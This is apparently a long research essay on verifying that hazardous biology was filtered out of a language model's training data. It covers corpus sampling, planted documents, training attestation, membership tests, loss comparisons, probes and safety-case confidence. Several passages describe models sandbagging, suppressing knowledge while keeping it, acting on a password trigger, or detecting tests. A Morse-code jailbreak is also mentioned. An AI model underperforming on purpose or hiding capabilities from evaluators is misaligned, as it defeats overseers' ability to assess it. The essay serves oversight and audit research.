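An AI model could read all billion documents, which would remove the sampling error, but it would still make mistakes. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a safety classifier scored a large web corpus, and a second check of 975 documents that it had rated as severely harmful confirmed only 2.7% of them. Another 61% were benign, including safety data sheets and source code. False alarms like these mostly waste time, since people can read what the model flags. The auditor also has to look for hazardous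 documents that the model passed, which means sampling again. Even if a sample of 30,000 passed documents were clean, about 100,000 hazardous ones could remain among the rest. A second AI model could help, but only to the extent that its errors differ from the first one's.

### Sampling suspect sources more heavily

Unwanted text is often concentrated in a few sources. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) estimated that material such as pornography and gambling advertisements polluted between 0.5% and 83% of each of the 11 Chinese corpora it examined. Nobody has published comparable figures for dangerous biology, but it is probably unevenly distributed too, so an auditor could take more of the sample from scientific sources.

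Suppose that 20 million of the billion documents are about life science, and that these include 1,900 of the corpus's 2,000 hazardous documents. A uniform sample of 30,000 would have about a 6% chance of including a hazardous document. If the auditor took half the sample from the life science documents, the chance would be about 76%.

However, weighting the sample makes a clean result less informative about the other sources. A clean sample of 15,000 documents from life science and 15,000 from the other sources would limit the hazardous documents in life science to about 4,000, compared with about 100,000 for the uniform sample, but it would allow up to 196,000 elsewhere. Weighted sampling is better for finding hazardous documents, but uniform sampling gives a tighter limit on the whole corpus unless the auditor has other evidence that the remaining sources are clean.

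### Planting known documents

Sampling after the filter has run requires a great deal of reading because hazardous documents are rare by then. An auditor can instead insert, say, 1,000 hazardous documents into the raw data, run the filter, and count how many of them it removes. If it removes 990, its recall on documents of that kind is 99%, with a 95% confidence range of roughly 98.2% to 99.5%.

Combining this with a sample can save years of reading. Suppose the auditor spends about ten months reading 100,000 documents from the unfiltered corpus and finds 10 hazardous ones. The best estimate is then 100,000 hazardous documents in the billion, with a plausible range of about 48,000 to 184,000. If the filter misses 1% of them, about 1,000 remain. Taking the unfavourable end of both ranges gives about 3,300. The auditor would have to read about 900,000 documents to reach a similar limit from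 the filtered corpus alone.

The saving depends on the planted documents resembling the real ones. Suppose 90% of the hazardous documents are technical papers like the planted ones, and the filter catches 99% of these. The other 10% are forum posts in plain language, and it catches 30% of those. Overall recall is then about 92%, so nearly eight times as many hazardous documents get through as the planted test suggested. The auditor could also plant forum posts, translations and lecture notes, but she can only plant kinds of documents she has thought of. If a model writes the planted documents, they may be unusually easy for a similar model to catch. Anthropic's synthetic test had this weakness.

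The people or agents who run the filter must not know which documents the auditor planted, or they could adjust it to catch those. The auditor must also keep a list of the planted documents and, before training begins, remove any that the filter missed. The same method can measure a reader's miss rate. If an auditor hides 100 known hazardous documents in a specialist's reading pile and he finds 80, his miss rate is about 20% and *s* is about 80%.

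Owners of dangerous data could plant text in it to help detect whether a model was trained on it without permission. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) recommends inserting "canaries", invented pieces of text chosen at random from a large set of candidates. If a model assigns a much higher probability to the chosen canary than to the unused candidates, this is unlikely to be chance. If a restricted database of virus measurements contained a few canaries, a developer whose model showed this pattern would have to explain why. But a model that didn't show it might still have been trained on the data.

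### Tying the corpus to the model

Sampling and planting are useful only if the auditor has the corpus the developer trained on. A developer could show her a clean corpus and train on another. According to *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026), claims about the data and code behind a model are rarely cryptographically bound to the model.

The basic tool is a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and finding two files with the same fingerprint is infeasible. A developer can publish the hash of a corpus before training, which commits the company to that corpus without revealing it. If the developer arranges the documents' hashes in a tree, where each hash above the bottom row is computed from the two below it, the auditor can pick a document at random and confirm that it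 belongs to the committed corpus. For a billion documents, this takes about 30 hashes. The auditor must choose the documents after the developer commits, because otherwise the developer could clean them up first.

A commitment does not show that the model came from the committed corpus. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call a method that would show this a proof-of-training-data. In their version, the developer gives the verifier the data, the training code and checkpoints saved throughout the run, and the check has three parts:

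1. The developer derives the model's starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset. Altering one document afterwards would change the entire order, so the developer can't easily invent a second dataset that would honestly lead to the same model.
2. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint remembers the data that came just before it. For a document *d* and weights *W*, the measure is (average loss on held-out text) − (loss on *d*). It usually peaks straight after the model trains on *d*, then fades.
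3. The verifier reruns suspicious stretches of training and compares the results with the saved checkpoints.

Testing 1% of the data adds about 1.3% to the computing used for training, not counting any reruns. In experiments with a 124-million-parameter model, the method exposed faked checkpoints and data that the developer had declared but left out. Undeclared data was harder to find. The memory test couldn't detect it, because the verifier can't test documents she doesn't know about. Rerunning the affected stretch of training revealed it, but the verifier first has to choose the right stretch. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a modest amount of data added in a few places, and a few hundred hazardous documents would be a very small addition.

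*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) addresses this weakness. During training, its software writes a signed record of every update, with fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after. Each record includes a hash of the previous one, so nobody can alter an entry unnoticed. The software also replays a random 1% of updates to check that the declared data produced the recorded change. It added at most 19% to training time in the main tests, for models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. It was almost certain to detect undeclared data in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model.

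Smaller amounts of undeclared data could still get through. If the random replays were the only safeguard, a developer who slipped such data into 300 updates would escape detection 5% of the time, and one who did so in a single update would escape 99% of the time. At the batch size Choi and colleagues used, one update covers about 490,000 tokens, or roughly 400 average-length documents. Replaying more updates would make detection more likely but slow training.

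The record can also show that a particular text was absent from the corpus. Checking this requires the record and the finished weights but not the corpus itself, so a biosecurity organisation could test an open-weight model against a private list of the most dangerous protocols. This is one of the few direct checks on the removal premise. But it relies on exact fingerprints, so a paraphrase or translation of a listed protocol would go undetected. It also depends on the developer being unable to tamper with the recording software, which Liu and Sharma treat as an engineering assumption. Outsiders can't use this check on models they can only query.

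Zero-knowledge proofs would require less trust, because they let a developer prove that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit that lets an auditor choose a calculation, such as counting the documents that contain two or more blocklist terms, and receive the answer with a proof that it is correct for the committed data. The difficulty is the extra computation. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) cites a system that took 16.7 seconds to prove a step that took 1.5 seconds to run, even for a small network that recognizes handwritten digits.

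Specialised hardware is a less demanding alternative. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor whose memory even the computer's operator can't read. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded into it, and a remote party can check the signature against the manufacturer's key. This process, called attestation, now works on systems with several linked AI chips. A developer could run the filter and the training code inside such an environment, and the auditor could confirm which program ran.

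In 2025 researchers disclosed two attacks that extract secrets from trusted execution environments through a device inserted between a machine's memory and its socket. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that machines in guarded data centres are harder to attack this way. That is reassuring if the attacker is an outsider, but less so if the developer being audited controls the data centre.

These records support the inventory premise by showing that the list of training data is complete and unaltered, but they don't show that the data is harmless. A developer could commit to a corpus full of virology protocols, train on exactly that corpus, and produce a perfect proof of having done so. Someone still has to find out what the listed documents contain.

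### Testing whether a model saw a text

Outsiders often have access to the model but not its training data. They can use a membership test, which estimates whether a text was in the training data by measuring how well the model predicts it. A model usually predicts a text slightly better if it was trained on it, but some texts are easy to predict even for a model that never saw them. The strongest tests therefore compare the model's predictions with those of reference models trained without the text.

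Researchers often score membership inference tests by AUC, the chance that a test ranks a random training document above a random document from outside the corpus. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models of up to about a billion parameters. Under realistic training conditions, the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.55.

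Training documents were not much easier to detect in larger models. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, ran 18 membership tests on OLMo 2 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, after matching the training documents with similar documents from outside the corpus. The best average AUC was 0.68. One of the two tests that reached it compares how well the model predicts a text with how much an ordinary compression program shrinks it. This test scored 0.78 on midtraining data, largely because curated mathematics was easy to detect, but 0.59 on pretraining data. When the training and outside documents were different kinds of text, some tests' scores shifted by up to 0.42, so a test could appear to work by picking up a difference in style.

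Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) removed that problem in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* by running the experiment themselves. They repeated the 50-billion-token midtraining of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, flipping a coin to decide which document from each of 7,814 similar pairs to add to the training data. The original model, trained on the same data except for the replaced parts, was a nearly perfect reference.

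Even with this reference, the AUC was 0.767 for documents that the model saw once. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, the test caught 3.8% of the seen ones. Tests without a reference model stayed close to chance. Outside auditors usually have no reference model. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) notes that someone facing a single deployed model can't train the references that the strongest tests need.

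Suppose an auditor uses the 3.8% test on the 24,453 papers that WMDP's creators labelled as hazardous. The test would flag about 245 if none of them were in the corpus, and about 247 if 100 had slipped past the filter. Chance alone would move the count by about 15, so the auditor could not tell the two cases apart.

Repetition makes documents easier to detect. The test detected 6% of the scientific papers that the model saw once, 41% of those it saw four times and 79% of those it saw eight times. These figures are imprecise because each comes from only about 100 pairs. Documents become harder to detect as training continues. Those from the early part of midtraining kept at most 21% of their initial effect by the end, so pretraining documents are probably even harder to detect.

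Membership tests are much better at detecting whole collections than single documents. With the near-perfect reference, Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a set of documents. With an earlier public checkpoint as the reference, they needed 87. The auditor also needs similar documents that weren't in the training data, because training on some scientific papers made the model better at predicting others. This effect was larger than the effect of training on a particular paper once. A collection test could reveal that a developer had used an entire restricted database, but it would miss a hundred restricted papers scattered among thousands of others.

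Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, combine evidence from the passages of a long document and limit the expected share of false accusations in a list of suspect documents. Their method assumes that a document was not in the training data unless there is strong evidence that it was. That is fair to a developer accused of copying a book. In a safety case, however, the developer has the burden of proof, and failing to detect a hazardous document doesn't show that it was absent.

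Seeing a document once made each of its tokens only about 2% more probable on average, and Hayes and colleagues found that even the training documents their test identified most confidently were almost impossible to extract word for word. A developer could argue that documents leaving such a faint trace can't have taught the model much. These results are reasonable evidence that the models hadn't memorised the text, but a misuser needs only the facts, and neither experiment measured whether the models had learned any.

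### When the data change during training

Algorithms can change the data mixture while a model trains, and in reinforcement learning the model writes much of its own training text. A sample the auditor took before training would then come from a different corpus than the one the model read. The training system could instead save each document the model reads with a fixed probability, such as 3 in 100,000, using random numbers that the developer can't predict. A billion readings would produce a sample of about 30,000, weighted by how often the model read each document. The 3/*n* limit would then apply to what the model read rather than to a list of files.

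The auditor needs to repeat planted-document tests whenever the filter changes or a new kind of source is added. If an AI agent edits the filter during the run, the auditor could plant documents continuously and track the share that the filter catches. Planting can still test the filter on text that the model itself writes, but it is harder to know what realistic planted documents would look like.

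Choi and colleagues' method can handle a series of large new datasets by deriving a new data order from each one. It doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance. Liu and Sharma's records contain a fingerprint of the data at each update, so they don't depend on a fixed dataset, but the published tests covered only pretraining. With either method, the auditor can verify the sequence of data without anyone having read it.

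### What access would an auditor need?

An outside auditor who wanted to use all of these checks would need:

- random documents of her own choosing from the raw corpus, the filtered corpus and the data the model read, at every stage of training
- permission to plant documents in the raw data without telling those who run the filter
- hashes of the data, fixed before she chooses her sample, and a record of every training update
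- the training code, the saved checkpoints and hardware similar to the developer's for rerunning parts of the training
- the probabilities the model gives to each token of a text, along with a close reference model and similar documents known to be absent from the corpus
- specialists who can recognise hazardous material, and a secure place for them to read it

This is far more than developers publish, and more than the disclosure laws routinely require them to hand over. Some of it would expose trade secrets, and the sample might contain dangerous protocols. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on computers that both sides trust and that have no outside connection. The developer would give the verifier only hashes in advance, and the data and weights would never leave those machines.

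## What can tests of the finished model show about what it never learned?

An auditor who can't inspect the corpus may still have access to the finished model. If the filter worked, the model should answer questions about the removed subject badly, predict text about it badly, learn it slowly when trained on it, and have no trace of the answers in its internal activity. The auditor can test each of these, but has to distinguish a model that never learned the subject from one that learned it and doesn't reveal it.

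### Low scores on capability tests

A low score is evidence of ignorance only if a model with the knowledge would probably have scored higher. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, expresses this as a formula. Suppose each attempt to draw out dangerous help succeeds with probability *q*₁ if the model has the knowledge and *q*₀ if it doesn't. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the odds that the model has the knowledge are multiplied by

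[(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ

Kaur gives two illustrations, both starting from even odds that the model has the knowledge. In the first, testers run 520 fixed prompts, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding if the model has the knowledge and a 1 in 2,000 chance if it doesn't. If all 520 fail, the chance that the model has the knowledge falls only to about 44%. In the second, skilled testers would succeed 90% of the time against a model with the knowledge and 10% of the time against one without it. A single failed attempt lowers the chance to 10%. About 4,400 fixed prompts would have to fail to provide as much evidence.

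Testers seldom know how likely their methods are to draw out dangerous knowledge that a model has. They could estimate this by using the same methods on a model that certainly has the knowledge, such as one trained on unfiltered data and given the same refusal training. If they can't get dangerous answers from that model either, their failure with the filtered model is little evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

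Models that fail a task without tools often succeed once testers provide better prompts and software. *Frontier Lag* (2026) therefore argues that a claim about a model's abilities is a claim about one testing setup unless it states how testers tried to draw out the model's best performance. Reviewers also ask whether the testers tried as hard as an attacker would. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 50% on this point. The developer had listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use but not explained why these would match a real attacker's efforts.

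A thorough evaluation may find a model safe to release for reasons that have little to do with ignorance. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, concluded that the model was safe to release. A model crosses Amazon's threshold for CBRN weapons if it gives a non-expert enough help, beyond what public sources provide, to reliably make and use such a weapon. Nova Premier scored 84% on WMDP's biology questions. Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, then asked it 120 more questions, and three specialists graded each answer. The model answered 78 directly, including 44 that the specialists thought it should definitely have refused. Its direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model often showed an ability that was necessary but not sufficient to cross the threshold for biological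 weapons.

Nova Premier therefore knew a good deal about the subject even though it was below the threshold. The verdict could support a claim that the model gives limited help to someone trying to misuse it, but not that it lacks hazardous knowledge. The model also refused or partly deflected the other 42 questions, which is not evidence that it didn't know the answers. METR, an evaluation organisation that reviewed Amazon's separate tests of automated AI research, recommended repeating some of them with the safeguards turned off, but doubted that better prompts or modest fine-tuning would change its conclusion about that ability.

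Meta judged Muse Spark likely to be "high risk" before safeguards, while Nova Premier received the opposite verdict. Muse Spark scored only about four points higher on WMDP's biology questions, so the different verdicts probably reflect the companies' other tests and thresholds.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful ability. It cites a system that had already been released when people discovered that it reliably gave bomb-making instructions if asked in Morse code.

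### Loss on hazardous text

An auditor can also measure a model's loss on hazardous text that was not in its training data. This avoids refusals, because the model only has to assign probabilities to the text. The loss is hard to interpret on its own, so the auditor needs to compare it with the losses of two reference models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues have published such a pair. A loss close to the filtered model's suggests that the tested model learned little about the subject.

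The references should match the tested model in size and general skill, because a larger model predicts all scientific prose better. Suppose an auditor measures these losses, which are invented for illustration:

| Model | Hazardous biology | Ordinary biology | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, unfiltered | 2.6 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Small, filtered | 3.1 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Larger model under test | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 |

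Judged by its loss on hazardous text alone, the larger model looks almost as knowledgeable as the unfiltered one, but subtracting its loss on ordinary biology makes it look like the filtered one. This correction may understate what the larger model knows. In the protein study, larger filtered models improved much less on viral proteins than on other proteins, so a larger model that knew nothing about the subject might have a difference between the two losses well above 0.7.

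Shilov and colleagues converted loss into a more useful unit, the number of training tokens on the withheld subject. They trained a series of ordinary models on the same harmless text plus increasing amounts of text on that subject, and plotted each model's loss against the amount. An auditor could use this curve to estimate how many hazardous tokens an ordinary model would have to be trained on to predict the subject as well as the tested model does.

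A developer could also raise the loss without removing the knowledge. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, studied this by teaching two small models the birth cities of invented people. For comparison, he trained versions that never saw some of these facts. To hide the same facts in other versions, he trained only the upper layers to stop giving the answers. The lower layers did not change, so they still encoded the cities.

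The models that hid the facts gave the correct cities far less probability than the models that had never learned them. In the larger of the two models, the average loss on the correct city was 11.4 nats for the never-taught version and about 70 for the versions that hid it. If a model was never taught about a person, there is no reason for that person's true birthplace to rank especially low. An unusually high loss can therefore be a sign of suppression, and an auditor can measure the loss from output probabilities alone. Part of the increase came from general damage, since the loss also rose for invented people whom no model had learned about.

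A reference model that was never taught the facts is not an exact standard either. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught invented facts to models from five families and trained the never-taught reference models more than once. For one fact in ten, the loss moved by more than about 0.93 nats between repetitions. When they set fixed pass marks for a battery of tests, the never-taught reference passed all of them in only 1 of 45 cases. A safety case therefore can't rely on a small difference in loss, because retraining alone could produce one.

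Test results also depend on the wording of the text. Yang and Yeung found that some models closely matched never-taught models on the phrasings used in training, but had a loss about 2.8 nats lower when the same facts appeared in new words. These models had kept the facts and suppressed only the familiar phrasings. An auditor should test with new wording as well as copies of known documents.

### Who should hold the hazardous text?

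The people who hold the test text have to keep it private because it is hazardous and because a developer who trained on it would spoil the test. A developer who knew the answers could also cheat. Yang and Yeung lowered models' scores for the forgotten answers by a fixed amount, which defeated all their output-based tests in 12 of 45 cases.

Access to the WMDP papers requires registration, which would be weak protection for real weapons protocols. A biosecurity organisation could keep the protocols on its own machines and run open-weight models there. For a closed model, sending the protocols through the developer's ordinary service would give them to the company under audit, so the developer and the organisation could instead run the test on sealed hardware that releases only average losses.

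Careful design can reduce the amount of hazardous text an auditor needs for a test. Yang and Yeung compared losses on the tested facts with losses on control facts that no model had learned. With four of each, the two groups can be arranged in 70 ways when ranked by loss, so a perfect separation would happen by chance 1 time in 70. That is too often for an auditor checking 20 models at once who wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm. With 16 control facts and still four tested facts, the chance falls to 1 in 4,845. Control facts can be harmless, so she can add as many as she likes. But testing four hazardous facts doesn't show whether a model knows the hundreds she didn't test.

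### How quickly the model relearns

Further training can quickly bring back hidden knowledge, but a model that never had it must learn it from scratch. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, the filtered models needed roughly seven times as much biology text to recover as a model that had gone through unlearning.

A capable model may learn a new subject quickly, so fast learning alone doesn't show that the model was trained on the subject before. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, larger models needed less medical text, relative to their pretraining, to catch up with unfiltered ones. An auditor should compare the model with one of the same size and general skill whose training data was filtered to remove the subject, training both on the same text with the same settings. Without such a reference, she could measure how quickly the model learns a harmless subject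 that is supposedly just as new to it. If it learns the hazardous subject much faster, it may have been trained on that subject before.

Kaleem's design separates remembering from learning more cleanly. He fine-tuned each model on half of the people it had forgotten and tested it on the other half. One person's birthplace doesn't reveal another's, so a gain on the other half suggests that the training revived old knowledge. He also fine-tuned the models on people they had never learned about, and subtracted any gain this produced. Real biology is harder to divide this way, because learning about one virus can help a model answer questions about another. A filtered model might therefore improve on the other half even if it had no hidden knowledge.

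The training text also affects the result. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that text with the same sentence structure as the forgotten documents restored knowledge much faster than text that resembled the test questions. The text with matching structure restored almost all the forgotten information after about 24 steps. A tester who used unsuitable text might take slow relearning as evidence that the model never had the knowledge.

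Relearning tests on hazardous text create the model that the filter was meant to prevent, so testers would have to keep it secure and delete it afterwards. A safer first test is to train the finished model further on ordinary text. When O'Brien and colleagues did this, circuit-broken models regained hazardous knowledge and filtered models did not. If dangerous answers return after ordinary training, the model still had the knowledge, but it may have it even if they don't return.

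### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for an answer in the model's internal activity. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict the answer from that activity. The logit lens converts the activity in a middle layer into a prediction, as though that layer were the last.

Kaleem checked these methods on his models, where he knew which ones held the facts. He used AUC (0.5 is guessing) to score how well each method distinguished models that hid the facts from models that never learned them. Judging by the models' answers scored 0.51 to 0.58, probes on the last layer scored 0.81 to 0.89, and the logit lens scored 0.88 to 1.00. An auditor who looked only at the answers would have concluded that the hidden facts were gone.

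Probes were less reliable on models that had gone through two standard unlearning methods. They could barely distinguish these models from never-taught ones, with scores of 0.50 to 0.62, yet the unlearned models still relearned the facts faster than never-taught ones. A probe can therefore prove that a model holds an answer but can't prove that the answer is absent, because the model might store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Kaleem's models had at most 596 million parameters, and the facts were single words, so nobody knows how these methods would perform on a laboratory protocol in a frontier model.

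*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to examine a model's internal activity. Its analysis attributes the suppression of outputs to the decoder, the part of a model that turns internal activity into words, and the erasure of knowledge to the rest of the network. A developer can change the decoder enough to stop the model from giving an answer without removing the knowledge.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a police technique in which examiners show a suspect the true detail of a crime among decoys and look for a stronger reaction to it. The method gives a model a multiple-choice question and uses the model's internal activity to identify the option it treats as correct. When Dingeto told eight models to answer falsely, the method found the right option 70% to 87% of the time on questions they knew and 28% to 40% of the time on questions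 they didn't know. It also worked on a model that other researchers had trained to answer properly only when the prompt contained a password.

After unlearning, the signal fell to the level seen on questions whose answers the models had never known. Dingeto accepts that light fine-tuning can bring back some of this knowledge, so a low signal does not rule out knowledge that a misuser could recover. Someone could also train a model to obscure the signal.

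Probes also work only when the auditor already knows the answer. She can test whether a model recognises a particular mutation, but she can't search its weights for every dangerous fact. Finding that a model recognises the general subject doesn't help much either, because the filtered medical models could do that too.

### How the two kinds of evidence fail

Evidence from the training data is unreliable when the records are incomplete, the filter misses documents, or the model works out a fact that no document states. Tests of the model can reveal dangerous knowledge in all three cases, because they measure what it knows, whatever the source. But they cover only the questions that testers ask. As Dingeto notes, a model may also underperform on purpose, whereas records of the training data don't depend on how the model behaves.

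Comparing an audit of the training corpus with tests of the finished model can reveal errors that neither would reveal alone. Suppose an audit estimates that 2,000 hazardous documents remain in the corpus, or about 2.4 million tokens at 1,200 tokens each. If the model predicts hazardous text as well as a reference model trained on 20 million such tokens, the audit probably missed some hazardous text, or the model learned the subject in some other way. If instead the corpus contained far more hazardous text than the model seemed to have learned from, the tests might be too weak.

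This check is much less useful if the same AI system labels the corpus and writes the tests, because it could fail to recognise the same hazardous material in both tasks. The results of the audit and the tests would then agree because of the same mistake.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model has some piece of dangerous knowledge, and a clean audit of the corpus divides the odds by 10. The probability falls to about 9%. Suppose a failed attempt to draw out the knowledge would, on its own, divide the odds by 5. If the two results are independent, the probability falls further, to about 2%. If a single blind spot explains both, the failed attempt adds no evidence and the probability stays at about 9%.

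Kaur describes a similar limit for a model that detects when it is being tested and follows the same strategy in every test. No number of tests can reveal more than that strategy allows. The same reasoning would apply to a labelling system if both kinds of evidence had to pass through it.

Using a different company's model for the tests would help only partly, since leading models share many of their errors. Specialists could write some of the test questions from their own knowledge and keep those questions from every system that works on the corpus. But if the same specialists also wrote the filter's definition of hazardous material, their questions would still miss some of what the filter misses.

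A developer can check whether the audit and the tests share blind spots. It could train a small model on a corpus with some harmless stand-in documents deliberately left in, including plain-language ones, without telling the people or systems that run the audit and the tests. If neither finds the stand-ins, their agreement that the real corpus is clean is very weak evidence.

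## How strong a safety case can be built from the evidence that remains?

Audits of the corpus and tests of the finished model each miss things, and a developer has to decide how strong a safety claim they support together. Suppose a company has trained a large general-purpose model on a billion documents. A language model labelled the documents for hazardous biology, other models wrote about a third of the text, and an algorithm chose the data mixture. People have read samples of the corpus but have not audited it. The company wants to argue that the model is safe because of its training data.

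### The claim, the setting and the harm

Clymer and colleagues advise developers to describe the whole system and the outcomes they must prevent before they argue anything about the model. For this company, that gives:

- *System:* the model inside the company's own service. The company keeps the weights private and offers no web search or fine-tuning, but users can paste documents into the prompt.
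- *Harm:* someone with no training in biology uses the model to make and release a pathogen that kills at least 1,000 people.
- *Period:* twelve months from release.
- *Claim:* the model lacks the knowledge that such a person would need from it.

This setting favours the company. If it published the weights, the persistence premise would fail against anyone with suitable data and a modest budget.

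### Evidence and doubts under each premise

The company can use BioTIER's tiers to define dangerous knowledge, and outsiders can criticise those tiers without seeing the corpus. But the BioTIER tests suggested that developers can overlook a whole dangerous theme. If the company's definition omits one, its filter, audit and tests will probably all miss it.

Signed records of every training update, checked by rerunning a random sample of them, can show that the declared data produced the model. But AI models wrote a third of the text in that data, and the records can't establish what those models had learned because their own training data is mostly unpublished.

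Tests with planted documents and a sample read by people suggest that about 1,000 hazardous documents remained in the training data after removal, or 3,300 on unfavourable assumptions. The strongest reason for doubt is that nobody knows how many documents a large model needs to learn a hazardous fact.

A model may reconstruct withheld knowledge by reasoning from the data it was trained on. Small filtered models stayed ignorant of the withheld subject, and reasoning cannot supply a result that only an experiment could settle. But models that reason better draw more from the same evidence. Image generators give another reason for caution. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), some still produced unsafe images after training on pools with no image labelled unsafe, and the rate was 23.1% when the training images were real. Changing the safety filter did not remove the effect. Producing unsafe images is closer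 to a propensity than to knowing a protocol, so the result may not carry over to dangerous knowledge.

The company's best evidence that the model will continue to lack dangerous knowledge is that customers cannot fine-tune it or connect it to a search tool. Filtered language models also did not acquire the missing knowledge after further training on ordinary text. In *No Safe Dose*, by contrast, fine-tuning on only safe images raised the rate of unsafe output in every condition. The most serious doubt is that a user can paste in a paper, and filtered models can use it.

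### How confidence combines

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a method for building and challenging safety cases, gives two rules for combining confidence. If the premises are independent, the developer multiplies their probabilities. If nothing is known about their dependence, the doubt about the conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about the premises:

P(all five hold) ≥ 1 − Σ(1 − *p*ᵢ)

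With 95% confidence in each of five premises, the probability that all five hold is at least 1 − 5 × 0.05, or 75%, by the sum rule. It is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, if the premises are independent, and could be as high as 95% if they always failed together.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied both rules to part of a safety case about cyberattacks. That part had seven components, and each needed about 99.3% confidence for them to reach 95% together. The five premises here would each need about 99% to reach the same level. The paper lists independence as an assumption of the sum rule, but the inequality above holds without it.

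The evidence for the imagined model is much weaker than that. The table gives illustrative figures that a cautious reviewer might assign. Their product is 36%, and the lower bound from the sum rule is only 10%.

| Premise | Assumed confidence | Confidence in all five if this premise rose to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | 90% | 38% |
| Inventory | 85% | 41% |
| Removal | 70% | 49% |
| Reconstruction | 85% | 41% |
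| Persistence | 80% | 43% |

Better evidence for removal would help most, because removal is the weakest premise. The company could gather this evidence by planting invented, harmless facts in the corpus before training. It would put some facts in one document, some in ten and some in a hundred, then test the finished model on all of them. This would show roughly how much text a model of that size needs to learn a fact, and so whether 1,000 leftover documents matter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that experiments on pretraining data are expensive, error-prone and slow to give results. Planting facts in a run the company already intends to do avoids much of the expense, but the company would still have to wait until after training for the results.

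Barrett and colleagues would also consider how much work it takes to settle each doubt and how likely the doubt is to be justified. On that basis, the company might start with persistence, because it could stop accepting pasted scientific papers within a day, though this would somewhat inconvenience its customers.

These percentages are more useful for comparing options than for deciding whether a model is safe. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, only one of whom viewed quantifying confidence positively. The product rule also gives more thorough arguments lower confidence, because splitting a premise into several parts adds more probabilities to multiply.

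*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) scores belief, disbelief and uncertainty separately instead of giving one percentage. Under this approach, most of the doubt about removal would count as uncertainty, which research could reduce. Much of the doubt about persistence would count as disbelief, because experiments have already shown how the premise fails, and reducing that disbelief would require changing the product.

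Confidence in the claim also differs from the probability of harm, because even if the model had the knowledge, someone would still have to try to use it and succeed. Suppose the chance of this in the year is 0.4% if the model has the knowledge. With 77% confidence that it doesn't, the estimated risk falls to about 0.09%, just below the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues give as an example of an acceptable threshold. But this is only about a fourfold reduction, and the remaining risk is far above the example objective of one in ten million per year that Buhl and colleagues discuss.

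### Three versions of the case

A human audit would increase confidence in the inventory and removal premises. If people traced the sources and labelled enough documents to raise the inventory premise to 95% and the removal premise to 80%, confidence that all five premises hold would rise from 36% to 47%. The gain is modest because the audit would not affect the other three premises.

Tests of the finished model add direct evidence of whether it has the knowledge. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a failed attempt to draw out the knowledge divides the odds that the model has it by five. At 36% confidence that the model lacks the knowledge, those odds are about 1.75 to 1, so the failed attempt raises confidence to 74%. If the audit and the tests shared a blind spot, confidence might stay at 36%. A human auditor is less likely to share a model's blind spots, so the main benefit of a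 human audit may be that the tests can then raise confidence by the full amount.

If the company has only model tests, it has no support for its claims about inventory or removal. Under the method that Barrett and colleagues use, a claim with unresolved doubts counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. The company would have to start from what comparable models usually know. Many of them score far above chance on WMDP, so a reviewer might begin with a 10% probability that this model lacks the knowledge. If the model failed the same test, that probability would rise to 36%.

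| Version | All five premises | After the tests | Claim the company can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-audited corpus | 47% | 81% | The model probably did not learn the rare hazardous material in a published definition |
| AI-curated corpus with technical checks | 36% | 74%, or 36% with a shared blind spot | The model gives a novice no more than a search engine would, if a trial with people agrees |
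| AI-curated corpus with model tests alone | No figure | 36% | Testers using stated methods did not draw out the knowledge by a stated date |

These calculations assume the model has dangerous knowledge whenever a premise fails, which is too pessimistic. For example, a developer's inventory of training data may be incomplete, but the unlisted documents may be harmless.

### Narrowing the claim

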